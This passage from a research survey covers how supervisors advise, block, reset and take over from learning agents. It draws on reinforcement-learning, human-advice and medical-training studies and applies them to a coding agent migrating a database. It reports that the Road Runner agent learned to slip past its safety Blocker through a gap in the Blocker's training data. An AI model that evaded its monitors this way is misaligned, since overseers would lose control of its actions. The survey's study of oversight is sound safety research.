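Before language models, researchers studied a simpler version of the problem in which one reinforcement learner teaches another. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, let the teacher suggest an action only a limited number of times. In their experiments with Mountain Car and the video game Pac-Man, the same amount of advice affected learning differently depending on when the teacher gave it.

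One of the rules in this line of work is importance advising. The teacher already has a value estimate Q(s, a) for each action and uses it to calculate how much is at stake in the student's current state:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

The teacher gives advice only if I(s) is above a fixed threshold and some of the budget is left.

Suppose the agent repairing the database migration faces three decisions in turn, and the supervisor can send only one message. When the agent names a new column, the best choice is worth 10 and the worst 9, so I = 1. When it orders two steps, the values are 10 and 4, so I = 6. When it chooses which database to run the migration on, the values are 10 and −90, so I = 100. With a threshold of 20, the supervisor sends the message about the choice of database. A supervisor who sent it at the first opportunity would have used it on the column name.

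The rule depends on how much the agent could lose, but not on how likely the agent is to lose it. If the agent picks the wrong database only once in 100 times, staying silent there loses 1 point on average. If it gets the order of steps wrong half the time, staying silent loses 3, so advice about the order would be worth more. In a refinement called mistake correcting, the student first announces its intended action, so the teacher can save its advice for important states where that action is wrong. A coding agent already announces its intended action whenever it proposes a command.

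Importance advising also depends on a teacher with reliable value estimates. Supervisors of coding agents have no table of Q values, so they have to estimate the stakes from signs such as whether the agent can undo the command. A limit on messages also doesn't account for the effort of watching. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (2016) therefore counts the teacher's attention as well, and reduces the attention required by having student and teacher jointly initiate the advice.

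More recent systems use language models trained to decide when to speak. Teo and colleagues list several from 2025 and 2026, but note that these generally choose whether to speak once per conversational turn or once per decision, whereas a teacher in INT-BENCH can interrupt partway through a line of reasoning.

### Learning when advice will help

A supervisor without Q values can still learn from past cases when advice tends to help. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested this with an algorithm advising people. They recruited 1,096 participants online and asked each to estimate how likely 50 criminal defendants were to break the terms of their pretrial release. Participants first made their own estimate for each defendant. Depending on the experimental condition, they might then see an algorithm's estimate and could revise theirs.

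In the main condition, a second program decided whether to show the advice. Noti and Chen had trained it on 6,250 earlier human estimates to recognise when the algorithm's estimate was likely to be more accurate than the person's. It showed the advice in 37 percent of cases. The accuracy score in the table is 1 minus the squared error, so an estimate of 30 percent for a defendant who kept the conditions scores 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.

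| When participants saw the advice | Cases in which showing or withholding it was right (%) | Accuracy of final estimate | First estimate at least as accurate as the algorithm's (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 52.5 | 0.719 | 52.5 |
| Always | 42.0 | 0.770 | 58.0 |
| At random | 58.4 | 0.755 | 56.8 |
| When the trained program chose | 74.1 | 0.781 | 62.5 |
| Only when it was truly better | 100 | 0.825 | 60.6 |

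Advice given at random moments produced worse estimates than constant advice, so reducing the amount of advice did not help by itself. Advice given at well-chosen moments improved on constant advice by only 0.011. The last row, which relied on knowing each defendant's actual outcome, shows how much choosing the moments more accurately could improve the results.

People also paid more attention to advice when they saw less of it. When the advice differed from their own estimate, they adopted the exact advice in 74 percent of cases where the trained program showed it, compared with 31 percent when they always saw it. Other differences between the two conditions could explain that gap, but participants in the random condition who happened to get less advice also followed it more closely.

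The last column gives some evidence of learning. Participants' first estimates improved relative to the algorithm's during the session only in the two conditions where the advice was well chosen. As they improved, the trained program showed them less advice, much as a teacher gradually withdraws help. But their first estimates became only slightly more accurate about the defendants, so part of what they learned was to agree with the algorithm.

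People who always saw the algorithm's estimates also almost stopped predicting that a defendant had zero risk, a prediction the algorithm never made. This was a drawback because participants were more accurate than usual when they predicted zero. People who received advice only from the trained program kept this strength, and predicted zero in 11 percent of cases.

### Closer supervision of trainee doctors

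The experiments described so far used problems in which a mistake hurts nobody. Hospitals have to teach doctors while treating patients, which is closer to supervising an agent on live systems. *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety* (Finn, Metlay and colleagues, 2018) reports a nine-month randomised trial in a large teaching hospital. Each of the 22 senior doctors worked under two arrangements, in random order. In one, they joined the trainees' morning rounds of patients already in the hospital. In the other, they stayed away from those rounds but remained available. According to a summary of the trial on PSNet (2019), a US patient-safety site, the senior doctors in the second arrangement discussed these patients with the trainees later in the day, and they supervised new admissions directly in both. The trial therefore compared help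 while the trainees were making a plan with a review some hours later.

The medical error rate was 15 percent lower with the senior doctor present, at 91.1 errors per 1,000 patient-days compared with 107.6 without (a patient-day is one patient's stay for one day). This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Finn and colleagues concluded that closer supervision did not significantly reduce errors, but the trial can't rule out a 15 percent reduction, which would matter to patients.

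The effect on the trainees was clearer. First-year trainees spoke for 55 minutes on rounds with the senior doctor present and 64 minutes without, although the rounds took the same time. Of these trainees, 72 percent felt autonomous with the senior doctor present and 91 percent without. The gap was wider among the more experienced trainees (58 versus 97 percent). The senior doctors rated the quality of care higher when they took part.

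The trial did not measure whether either arrangement produced better doctors. Speaking less and feeling less autonomous may reduce learning, but trainees also have other reasons to prefer less supervision. Surveys in *Micromanagement During Clinical Supervision* found that trainees tend to want less supervision than their seniors want to give. The hospital's programme also emphasised autonomy, as The Hospitalist points out, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

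More contact with senior doctors can even improve training, at least in the trainees' opinion. In *A Controlled Investigation of Optimal Internal Medicine Ward Team Structure*, a Los Angeles hospital reduced the number of trainees per senior doctor from five to two or three. Trainees rated their education and the time spent on teaching more highly, and patients did no better or worse. The smaller teams may explain some of the higher ratings, and senior doctors with more time don't necessarily intervene earlier.

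*Association between independent practice time and patient outcomes in the emergency department* used records from three hospitals in Taiwan to examine how long trainees treated patients alone before a senior doctor stepped in. Patients whose trainee had 30 to 120 minutes alone were no more likely to die within a week or return within three days than those whose trainee had less than 30 minutes. After more than 120 minutes, return visits and costs were higher. The study did not assign these times at random, and senior doctors gave trainees less independence with the most and least urgent cases, so the worse results after two hours may partly reflect differences between patients.

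### What carries over to AI agents

A supervisor who intervenes early has less evidence and so raises more false alarms, whether the learner is a person or a program. This is the result that carries over most clearly to supervising AI agents. INT-BENCH demonstrated it with an AI student, and also showed that a false alarm can turn good work into bad. The lesson about saving limited advice for the moments when most is at stake also transfers easily, because it came from work with artificial agents.

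Like people with an adviser, an agent in training may copy its supervisor's blind spots. If the supervisor corrects it constantly and the corrections become training data, the agent may lose good habits that the supervisor lacks. Noti and Chen observed this tendency only in people, so for agents it remains a guess.

Much of the rest depends on human psychology. Trainee doctors who lose their autonomy may become discouraged, and people who see constant advice may start to ignore it out of habit or fatigue. An AI agent has no career and doesn't tire over a shift. It may still respond differently to the tenth warning than to the first, because the earlier warnings are in its context, but we can't predict how from experiments on people.

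Human learners and agents also differ in retention. The guidance hypothesis concerns learners who practise with feedback and later have to manage without it. The nearest parallel is an agent whose weights change in training, and AutoScaffold's household student did score slightly worse after training with hints in every group than after training with none. The mechanism is different, though, because a person may gain persistence or insight from a problem they fail to solve. Under GRPO, delaying help benefits an agent only if some of its attempts succeed. With a deployed agent, delaying help mainly benefits the supervisor, who gets better evidence of what the agent can do alone.

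A good time to decide whether to intervene with a coding agent is often when it proposes a command, because the supervisor can see where its reasoning has led and the command has not run yet. While the agent is only reading files and forming a theory about the failed migration, a wrong idea wastes a few minutes, and the agent may correct it unaided. An earlier hint makes sense when a wrong start would waste much more time, for instance if the agent is about to spend six hours rebuilding a database from the wrong backup.

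## When blocking and resetting an agent stops it from learning

Blocking the deletion command in the migration example saves the customer records, but for an agent in training it also removes an experience that would have changed its weights. This is the starting point of an argument that repeated blocking stops an agent from learning:

1. An agent that learns by trial finds out that an action is bad from what happens next. When the supervisor blocks the action, nothing happens next.
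2. Blocks and resets keep the agent away from parts of its environment, so it explores less and may miss good outcomes there as well as bad ones.
3. The agent trains in a world where someone catches its mistakes, and what works in that world may not work in the one it will face.
4. The agent comes to rely on being rescued, and fails once the supervisor has gone.

The conclusion could mean that the agent fails to learn its task, or that it learns the task but not how to stay out of trouble without supervision. The results of the experiments below, from 2017 to 2022, differ for the two meanings. Their agents were small and learned games or puzzles from scratch, so the numbers don't carry over to today's coding agents. The basic mechanism still applies, because reinforcement learning still works by rewarding what the agent has tried.

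### Blocking a learner in three Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried a three-stage method for letting an agent learn a task without making a single catastrophic mistake.

1. For 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person blocked it, substituted a safe action and gave the agent a penalty instead of the usual reward.
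2. The researchers paused the game and trained an image classifier, which they called the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions.
3. The Blocker took over for another 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed. It never retired.

Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose an outcome in each game to treat as one. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot the barriers that protect it. In Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level, which mostly happens when the Coyote catches it. The person could prevent each of these at the last moment without being good at the game.

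Agents without supervision caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With blocking, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, blocking cut the death rate fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

Saunders and colleagues considered whether blocking might make the games harder to learn, since replacing the agent's action with another changes how the game responds to the agent. They saw no harm to learning. The blocked agents improved faster and scored much higher than agents that were penalized for catastrophic actions but could still take them.

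That result counts against the simplest form of the argument, although the comparison has limits. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the comparison agents could earn in an episode, so their learning conditions were hardly normal. The blocks also prevented little that the agents needed to do. A Pong player can win without going near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the blocks ruled out shooting a slit through a barrier and attacking from behind it, but the agents didn't appear to use that strategy anyway.

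A stricter Blocker would probably have done more harm. The Blocker scored each proposed action and blocked those above a threshold. The researchers started with a very low threshold, which blocks many harmless actions, and raised it until the agent could learn the task. This procedure makes sense only if enough false alarms make a task unlearnable.

### Why the agent kept trying

After mastering Pong, the agent still tried to enter the forbidden zone about once every 100 episodes. The missing consequence can't fully explain this, because the agent received a penalty each time. To find the cause, Saunders and colleagues counted the attempts under four conditions. They either kept updating the agent's weights or froze them, and either let it choose actions with some randomness or made it always take the action it rated best.

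| Catastrophic attempts per episode in Pong | Weights still changing | Weights frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Some randomness in the choice | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the top-rated action | 0.079 | 0 |

Freezing the weights helped, but removing the randomness while the weights were still changing did not. This points to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on other things makes a neural network lose something it has learned. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 30 percent.

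The comparison agents, which did experience the catastrophes, never stopped causing them either. In Pong they seemed to need an occasional catastrophe to relearn how bad it was. The argument against blocking depends on unblocked agents retaining what they learn from their mistakes, which these agents didn't do.

The Road Runner agent still learned while it was being blocked, but it also learned to get past the blocks. A player that dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where the agent earned more points than on the second. An early version of the Blocker stopped the agent from doing this in the usual way, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait for the Coyote. The Blocker's training data presumably contained too few examples of that position, and the death rate climbed almost to the unsupervised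 level. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 frames of training data and retrained the Blocker, which reduced the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

Blocking can also affect what the Blocker learns. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed to train one as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person needs per observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations that go by for each such example. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that was already this careful, the same formula gives 110 days. That figure is hypothetical, but it exposes an awkward fact about training an automated checker. The better the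 agent behaves, the longer a person has to watch it to collect enough examples of bad behaviour.

### What the learner records after a block

The Blocker had to learn from examples what is dangerous. If designers can state the danger as a rule and have a rough model of the environment, a program can work out the safe actions in advance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) calls such a program a shield.

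One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. The agent controls a valve that lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second when open, and after each switch the valve must stay in position for three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow could bring the level to 100 before the valve can be closed. When the level gets too low, the shield requires the valve to be open until the tank holds at least 4 litres. It forbids an action only if the action could make a violation unavoidable.

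A shield can remove unsafe actions from the agent's options before the agent chooses, or it can check what the agent chose and replace any unsafe choice. With replacement, the agent proposes one action and the environment carries out another, so the designers have to decide what the agent should record about the action it proposed.

Suppose an agent in training can either check the database address first or delete the tables at once. Checking earns a reward of 5, and deleting the live tables earns −100. The agent initially estimates a reward of 0 for both actions. For simplicity, it replaces each estimate with the latest reward it receives for that action.

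| What the supervisor does about the deletion | Agent's estimate for deleting | Once the supervisor has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Lets it run | −100 | The agent avoids it |
| Removes it from the list of options | 0 | The agent prefers checking, but has no evidence against deleting |
| Runs the check instead and credits its reward to the deletion | 5 | The agent rates deleting as highly as checking |
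| Runs the check instead and penalises the proposal by 10 | −10 | The agent avoids it |

Removing the option works here only because checking brings a positive reward. If checking only took time and had an estimate of −1, the agent would rate the deletion higher, at 0, because it has never tried it. The outcome is less predictable with a neural network, because its estimate for a blocked action also depends on what it has learned in similar situations.

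Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training, because the agent's final policy may still propose unsafe actions even if the agent was penalized for each one. Their argument that a shielded agent can still find the best policy also depends on the shield staying on. They treat the environment and the shield together as one new environment, in which any standard learning method works as well as it would elsewhere, so the policy the agent finds is the best one for an environment that includes the shield.

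The shielded agents learned at least as well as unshielded ones in all four kinds of task tested. A simulated car with a shield learned faster and never hit a wall, while the unshielded version was still crashing at the end of training. In the water tank task, both versions found the best policy, but the shielded one found it sooner. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield made no difference to the score. These results are strong evidence that blocking needn't stop an agent from learning its task, but they don't show what the agent would do without the shield.

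### Telling the agent about the block

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested their agent with its shield removed. The agent played a two-player version of Snake in which each player steers a snake through a maze of corridors, collects apples of its own colour, and can also win by cutting off the other snake. At each crossing, the shield calculated the lowest possible risk of a collision over the next few moves for each corridor and blocked those above a set limit.

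The researchers trained four versions of an agent whose rewards encouraged it to approach its opponent. One had no shield, and another had a shield that blocked corridors without affecting what the agent recorded. The other two had "informed shields", which gave the agent a penalty of −100 for every blocked corridor, including those it had not tried to enter. After training, each agent played 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without.

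| How the agent trained | Wins in 1,000 games without a shield | Wins in 1,000 games with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield with a 1% risk limit, agent not told of blocks | 698 | 906 |
| Shield with a 1% risk limit, agent told | 776 | 919 |
| Shield with a 50% risk limit, agent told | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, how an agent had trained hardly mattered, and the differences in that column could easily be chance. With the shield off, the agent that wasn't told about the blocks during training won 172 fewer games than the one that had trained without a shield. The agent that was told won 78 more games than the one that wasn't, which closed a little under half of the gap. Agents therefore do learn from the consequences that blocking prevents, and telling them about a block replaces only part of that learning.

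Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the signal is hard to interpret because the penalty is for an action that might lead to a collision several moves later, so the agent has trouble connecting the action with the danger. The size of the penalty may also matter. Losing a game also brought −100, so under the strict limit, choosing a corridor with a 2 percent risk of collision was penalized as heavily as losing. A person who blocks a coding agent's command can explain the danger in words the agent can read, so these results don't set an upper limit on what an agent can learn from a block with a reason.

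During training, the shielded agents had all earned more reward than the unshielded one. A supervisor who judged them by their training scores would have expected them to do better without the shield too. Under the guidance hypothesis, judging people by their performance in training can lead to the same mistake.

### How intervention changes exploration

*Should artificial agents ask for help in human-robot collaborative problem-solving?* (Bennetot, Charisi and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2020) gives an example of help that slowed learning. The agent learned the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs from one peg to another. With three discs, the puzzle has 27 positions and at most three moves in each. The agent used Q-learning, a method that keeps a value Q for every move in every position and updates it after each try.

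In one version, an expert made the best possible move every second turn. At first, the agent needed about 10 moves to finish the puzzle with the expert's help, compared with about 100 when it played alone. After 400 episodes, however, the agent playing alone had overtaken the one with the expert. It reached the best solution after 1,000 episodes, while the agent with the expert took 3,000.

Bennetot and colleagues attribute the delay to exploration. The expert always pushed the game towards the goal, so the agent rarely or never reached some positions but kept spending time trying to reach them. The study is small, and the case is extreme because the expert took over every second turn, whether or not anything was wrong. The agent also kept a separate entry for each position, so unlike a neural network, it couldn't apply what it knew about one position to a similar one. Even under these conditions,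 the expert's help slowed learning but didn't stop it.

Blocking can also help an agent learn by letting it explore more. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tested shields on six tasks in which the agent moves around a grid, sees only part of its surroundings and rarely receives a reward. In a maze of traps, an agent choosing its moves at random crashed after about 12 steps. With a shield, it kept going for about 47 steps on average and reached the exit. In a task where the agent had to escape a faster robot, random moves succeeded about 1 percent of the time without a shield and 8 percent with one. An agent that reaches the goal more often has more successes to learn from, and in most of the tasks the shielded agents learned faster.

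An agent that is free to make mistakes can even learn to stop exploring. In another of the six tasks, the agent had to cross a grid while avoiding patrolling robots. Without a shield, it learned to stay in a corner where no robot could reach it. Its average reward was −100, while the best possible was 991.

Whether blocking helps or hinders learning depends on what the blocked action would have led to. Blocking an action that would end the attempt, for example by causing a crash, gives the agent more practice, but blocking one that could also lead to the goal takes away practice it needs. In one of the Snake experiments, an agent with the strict risk limit got slightly less reward in training than one with the loose limit. The strict shield kept it away from any apple with a slight risk of a collision, which gave the opponent time to finish first.

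### Soft and hard resets

A reset lets the agent enter a dangerous situation and then moves it back to safety. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (2020), Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues studied how far back to move the agent. They drew on how parents teach a child to cycle, first with training wheels and later by walking alongside, ready to catch the child. In their method, a program acts as the teacher and chooses from a fixed set of resets, each with its own trigger. The program doesn't need to be able to do the agent's task.

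Their first test was Frozen Lake, in which the student has to cross a 10-by-10 grid without falling into the water. The ice is slippery, so one move in five goes sideways. The student gains 6 points for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 for every other move. When the student came too close to the water, a soft reset moved it back one step, and a hard reset sent it back to the start. The researchers trained ten students under each arrangement and then tested them without a teacher.

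| Teaching in Frozen Lake | Success without the teacher (%) | Falls during training |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 76.8 | 3,076 |
| Hard resets only | 0.0 | 0 |
| Soft resets only, next to the water | 85.0 | 0 |
| Soft resets only, from two squares away | 82.7 | 0 |
| Interventions tried out afresh on each student | 57.4 | 0 |
| Soft resets, then hard resets | 96.0 | 0 |

Hard resets alone stopped learning completely. On a map with this much water, students went back to the start so often that they did not explore enough to reach the goal. This is the clearest case in favour of the argument, although the distance of the reset may not be the only cause. The method also penalises students who need more rescues than the teacher tolerates, and the teacher tolerated an average of 0.1 rescues per attempt with soft resets but none with hard ones.

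Soft resets alone let students find the goal and do better than students without a teacher, but their progress levelled off because a rescue barely reduced their reward. Suppose a shortcut saves ten moves, worth 0.10 in reward, but carries a 9 percent chance of slipping towards the water. With soft resets, each slip sets the student back only a step or two and the rescues stay within the tolerated rate, so the student has good reason to take the shortcut. Without the teacher, the shortcut still saves 0.10 but carries a 9 percent risk of losing the 6 points at the goal, an average loss of 0.54, so a student trained only with soft resets has learned the wrong route.

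The best arrangement began with soft resets and switched to hard ones once the student's reward was high enough and its need for rescues low enough. By then, the student knew how to reach the goal. After the switch, a rescue ended its progress, much as a fall would have without a teacher.

Turchetta and colleagues found this sequence by trying different ones on 30 students in turn, which is practical for small agents in a simulation but much less practical for a large model. The order and timing of the interventions clearly mattered. Students in the fifth row of the table also received a mixture of interventions, but their teacher spent part of each student's training finding out which ones worked, and they did worse than students with no teacher.

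The researchers ran a second test with Lunar Lander, a game in which the student has to land a spacecraft on a flat pad. The rugged ground around the pad changes every time, and the student can't sense how high it is above that ground. The teacher stopped the craft and moved it to a safer position when it left an imaginary funnel above the pad, or when it came down over the pad too fast or at too steep an angle. A wider funnel let the student fly farther from the pad.

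| Teaching in Lunar Lander | Success in the test (%) | Failures in the test (%) | Failures during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 90.1 | 7.9 | 1,228.8 |
| Narrow funnel only | 72.4 | 30.0 | 1.0 |
| Wide funnel only | 81.4 | 17.6 | 3.4 |
| Narrow funnel, then wide | 88.4 | 10.5 | 1.6 |

The printed figures for the narrow funnel add up to slightly more than 100 percent. When Turchetta and colleagues repeated the comparison with three random seeds, the figures for the narrow funnel were 72.7 percent successes and 23.4 percent crashes.

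Students with the narrow funnel learned quickly but saw too little of the sky to keep improving. The wide funnel was closer to real conditions, but students learned slowly with it. Starting narrow and switching to wide gave nearly the same success rate as training without a teacher, with about 1.6 failures in training compared with 1,229. In the repeated comparison, students with the teacher succeeded slightly more often, at 89.2 percent compared with 88.5 percent. The sequence also worked for students with noisy sensors, for whom it was not designed. They succeeded in 86.7 percent of landings, compared with 85.5 percent without a teacher.

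The teacher's interventions became harsher during training in Frozen Lake and looser in Lunar Lander. But in both games, training began under conditions in which a beginner could succeed and ended under conditions close to those the student would face alone. The similarity between late training and working alone seems to matter more for an agent's eventual independence than whether supervision gets lighter or heavier over time.

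### Taking the supervisor away

Carr and colleagues tested whether agents come to rely on a shield. They trained agents for 5,000 episodes and kept the shield on for the first 1,000. Then they either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The table shows how often the agents broke a safety rule, averaged over the six grid tasks and counting at most one violation per episode.

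| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |

The agents whose shield was removed all at once made many mistakes, which supports the claim that agents come to depend on rescue. Fading the shield out almost eliminated the problem. The shield was still active part of the time during training, which helped keep violations in that period to 27, but only five followed after training.

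Even when the shield was switched off suddenly, the grid agents committed half as many violations as agents that had never had one. In Snake, the shielded agents did worse than the unprotected one. Two differences probably explain this. First, the unprotected Snake agent learned the game well, while unprotected agents in the grid tasks often failed to learn at all, so starting with a shield helped much more there. Second, the grid agents kept training for up to 4,000 episodes after the shield went off, while the Snake agents could learn nothing more once they had to play without it. An agent that misses a lesson because of a block can still learn it later if someone lets it make mistakes then.

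Turchetta and colleagues offer a rule for deciding when a student is ready. Let κ be the failure rate that is acceptable once the student works alone, τ the rate at which it still needs rescuing, and κᵢ the rate of failures that the teacher can't prevent. The student is ready when

τ + κᵢ ≤ κ

The rule makes the worst-case assumption that every rescue prevented a failure. If one failure in 100 attempts is acceptable and the teacher catches everything, the student must need no more than one rescue in 100 attempts before the teacher leaves. By this measure, the tolerance of 0.1 rescues per attempt in Frozen Lake was far too loose for a student about to work alone. The rule is useful because a supervisor can apply it by counting interventions in a log, without first withdrawing the protection.

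### Where the argument holds

Blocking and resetting stop an agent from learning the task when they keep it from ever reaching success. Hard resets did this in Frozen Lake, and too many false alarms could do the same. The agent can still learn the task if it can succeed without the forbidden actions and the supervisor leaves its other options open, as in Pong and the water tank. Blocking can speed up learning in tasks where an early mistake ends the attempt.

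The claim that blocking stops an agent from learning to stay safe alone holds best when the supervisor gives the agent no signal about the blocks, leaves suddenly, and allows no further training. If the shield stays on permanently, the agent's failure to learn caution does little harm as long as the shield works. The Road Runner agent showed how much depends on the shield working, because an agent that has never learned caution provides no second safeguard when it finds a gap.

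The same reasoning applies to the group comparisons that train today's language models, although this is inferred from how GRPO works, not from an experiment. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the migration on disposable copies of the database, and four of them delete the tables. If the training software quietly restores the tables and all eight attempts finish the migration, every attempt gets the same reward and the model learns nothing about deleting, as in the soft-reset plateau. If a deletion instead ends the attempt with a reward of 0, the four attempts that deleted the tables each get an Aᵢ of −1 and the other four get +1.

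However, ending the attempt after a deletion would work poorly early in training. If the model deletes something in 95 percent of its attempts, about two-thirds of all groups of eight will contain no success, and the model will learn nothing from those groups either. Restoring the tables lets some attempts reach the end, so the model can at least learn how to do a migration. A team could restore the tables at first, then make a deletion end the attempt once a fair share of attempts finish without one. Both stages require disposable copies of the database. On a database that ten colleagues share, the block has to stay, and the agent has to learn about deletion somewhere else.

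## Taking over control, and whether to penalise the agent for it

An agent in training can learn from a block that one action was wrong, but not which action would have been right. A takeover can show it the right action, because the supervisor does the next stretch of work and the agent can record it. The designers then have to decide how much credit the agent gets if the task succeeds, and whether the takeover should count against it. Most of the evidence comes from robotics, where a person with a hand controller can take control of the robot's arm from the policy at any moment.

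### What the agent can learn from a takeover

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) explains that an agent's expected loss under behaviour cloning can grow with the square of the task's length, because recorded demonstrations rarely cover the agent's own errors. Doubling the length can therefore quadruple the loss. With DAgger (2011), an interactive method in which an expert afterwards gives the right action for each situation the agent reached, the worst-case loss grows only in proportion to the length.

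People used to steering a robot find it awkward to label situations afterwards. In HG-DAgger (2018), the person watches and takes the controls whenever they see fit, and the agent imitates what they do. In ThriftyDAgger (2021), a program decides when the person should take over, calling them when a situation looks new or risky. Both methods produce demonstrations from the states where the agent fails, and assume that the person's actions are worth copying.

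That second assumption is doubtful. The study behind *Q-OIL* recorded eight people, all familiar with remote control of robots, as they supervised a simulated arm on three tasks. The researchers estimated how many steps remained to the goal after each action. After a typical takeover action, the task needed 3.16 times as many steps as after the best available action, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations. In 30 percent of takeovers, the arm ended up further from the goal than it began. The person's action was better than the robot's in 52 to 70 percent of cases, depending on the participant.

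The researchers judged all this by a value function from a separately trained policy, which may undervalue good strategies that policy doesn't use. People and robots did settle on different strategies, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. An agent that copies every correction can end up mixing the two.

Imitation also wastes some of the information in a takeover. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, note that HG-DAgger learns from the person's action but not from the action it replaced. Their method trains a value estimate towards +1 for the person's action and −1 for the agent's rejected action in the same situation. It also treats the agent's behaviour as acceptable when nobody intervenes, and learns from it. With no other reward and no earlier training, a four-legged robot and a delivery robot each learned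 a task within 15 minutes. One of the tasks was driving forward without hitting anything, using raw camera images.

### Credit for a rescued success

Suppose a robot in training has to put a cup into a tight holder and receives a reward of 1 if the cup ends up in place. If it pushes at once, the cup goes in 20 percent of the time and otherwise jams. If it aligns the cup first, it succeeds 70 percent of the time, but the delay reduces its reward by 0.05. Whenever the cup jams, the supervisor takes over and always puts it in place.

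| How the learner treats a takeover | Value of pushing at once | Value of aligning first |
|---|---|---|
| Credits the rescued success in full | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Cuts off credit at the takeover | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Cuts off credit and charges 1 | −0.60 | 0.35 |

In the first row, every attempt ends in success, so the learner prefers the quicker action and does not learn that it usually fails. In the second row, the learner treats the takeover as the end of the attempt, with no further reward. Pushing is then worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.20, the same as it would be without a supervisor. The third row adds a charge of 1 for each takeover. This widens the gap in value between the two actions without changing their order.

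*TORL-VLA* (2026) applies the third rule to a real robot arm with touch sensors. A large pretrained policy proposes each movement, and a small network learns to adjust it. The robot acts in chunks of ten steps, each lasting half a second. One critic (a network that estimates value) learns from the task reward in the usual way. A second one, the intervention-censored critic, learns towards this target while the attempt continues:

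y = R − c·m + (1 − m)·γᴷ·Q′

R is the reward during the chunk, and Q′ is the critic's estimate for the next chunk. γ is a discount of 0.99 per step, and K is the number of steps in a chunk, which is 10. m is 1 if the agent was mostly in control of this chunk and the person was mostly in control of the next. When m is 1, the last term is zero, so later success doesn't count, and the agent receives a penalty c of 1.0.

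The penalty also applies to earlier mistakes. A chunk that leads inevitably to one ending in a takeover has a target of about −0.90, and the chunk before it has one of −0.82. This matters because people often take over some time after the real error, as they did in the *Q-OIL* recordings.

The ordinary critic still rewards success, including success that depended on a human rescue. The censored critic limits the ordinary critic's influence by penalising an adjustment only when the adjustment looks worse than what the pretrained policy proposed.

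The researchers tested the arm on placing a cup, closing a latch and handling an egg. With the censored critic it succeeded in 29 or 30 of 30 trials on each task, and without it in 26 to 28. These differences are small enough to be partly luck, but the effect on the supervisor's work was larger. In the last 50 training episodes on the latch task, people took control 7.5 times per episode with the censored critic and 13.1 times without it. The share of episodes that needed no takeover rose from 12 to 40 percent.

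The censored critic rated chunks just before a takeover below other chunks 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for the ordinary critic. But this test used the records the critics had learned from. When the censored critic rated the trained agent's own choices in those situations, the figure dropped to 81 percent. It also missed many takeovers, marking only 165 boundaries in 162 recorded episodes, although people took over far more often. Presumably most takeovers were too brief to fill half a chunk.

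*TORL-VLA* still attributes a takeover to the steps before it. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) instead credits the final outcome only to what the agent does after the person hands back control, and uses the takeover as a demonstration. This also keeps later failures from counting against a good correction. If the person corrects the robot well and it later drops the cup, a naive learner would penalise the correction.

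*Q-OIL* rewards takeovers instead of penalising them. The agent gets a bonus for the person's actions, on the assumption that even imperfect corrections point towards a promising part of the task. If the bonus also raised the value of the steps that led to the takeover, the agent would learn to get into trouble. The method prevents this with two critics. The critic that guides the agent includes the bonus, but takes its estimate of future value from a second critic, which is trained without the bonus.

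When the two critics were merged, success fell as the bonus increased. In a simple 20-by-20 grid, the merged version spread the bonus over every square the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck. With separate critics, success stayed stable across a fiftyfold range of bonuses. However, separating the critics confines only the bonus. The task critic still learns from rescued successes, so the problem in the cup example could remain.

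These three methods treat takeovers differently, but each stops the agent's earlier actions from getting credit for some of the takeover's benefit. The same precaution makes sense for a company that trains a coding agent on logged sessions, though none of these experiments tested a coding agent. Suppose the agent points a migration at the wrong database, and a programmer takes over and finishes the job. If the company rewards the whole session because the final tests pass, it also rewards the agent for choosing the wrong database. The company should at least give no credit to the steps before the takeover.

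### The case for a penalty

RLIF, the method of Luo, Dong and colleagues, uses the takeover as the only source of reward. The agent gets −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Recognising a mistake is easier than correcting it well.
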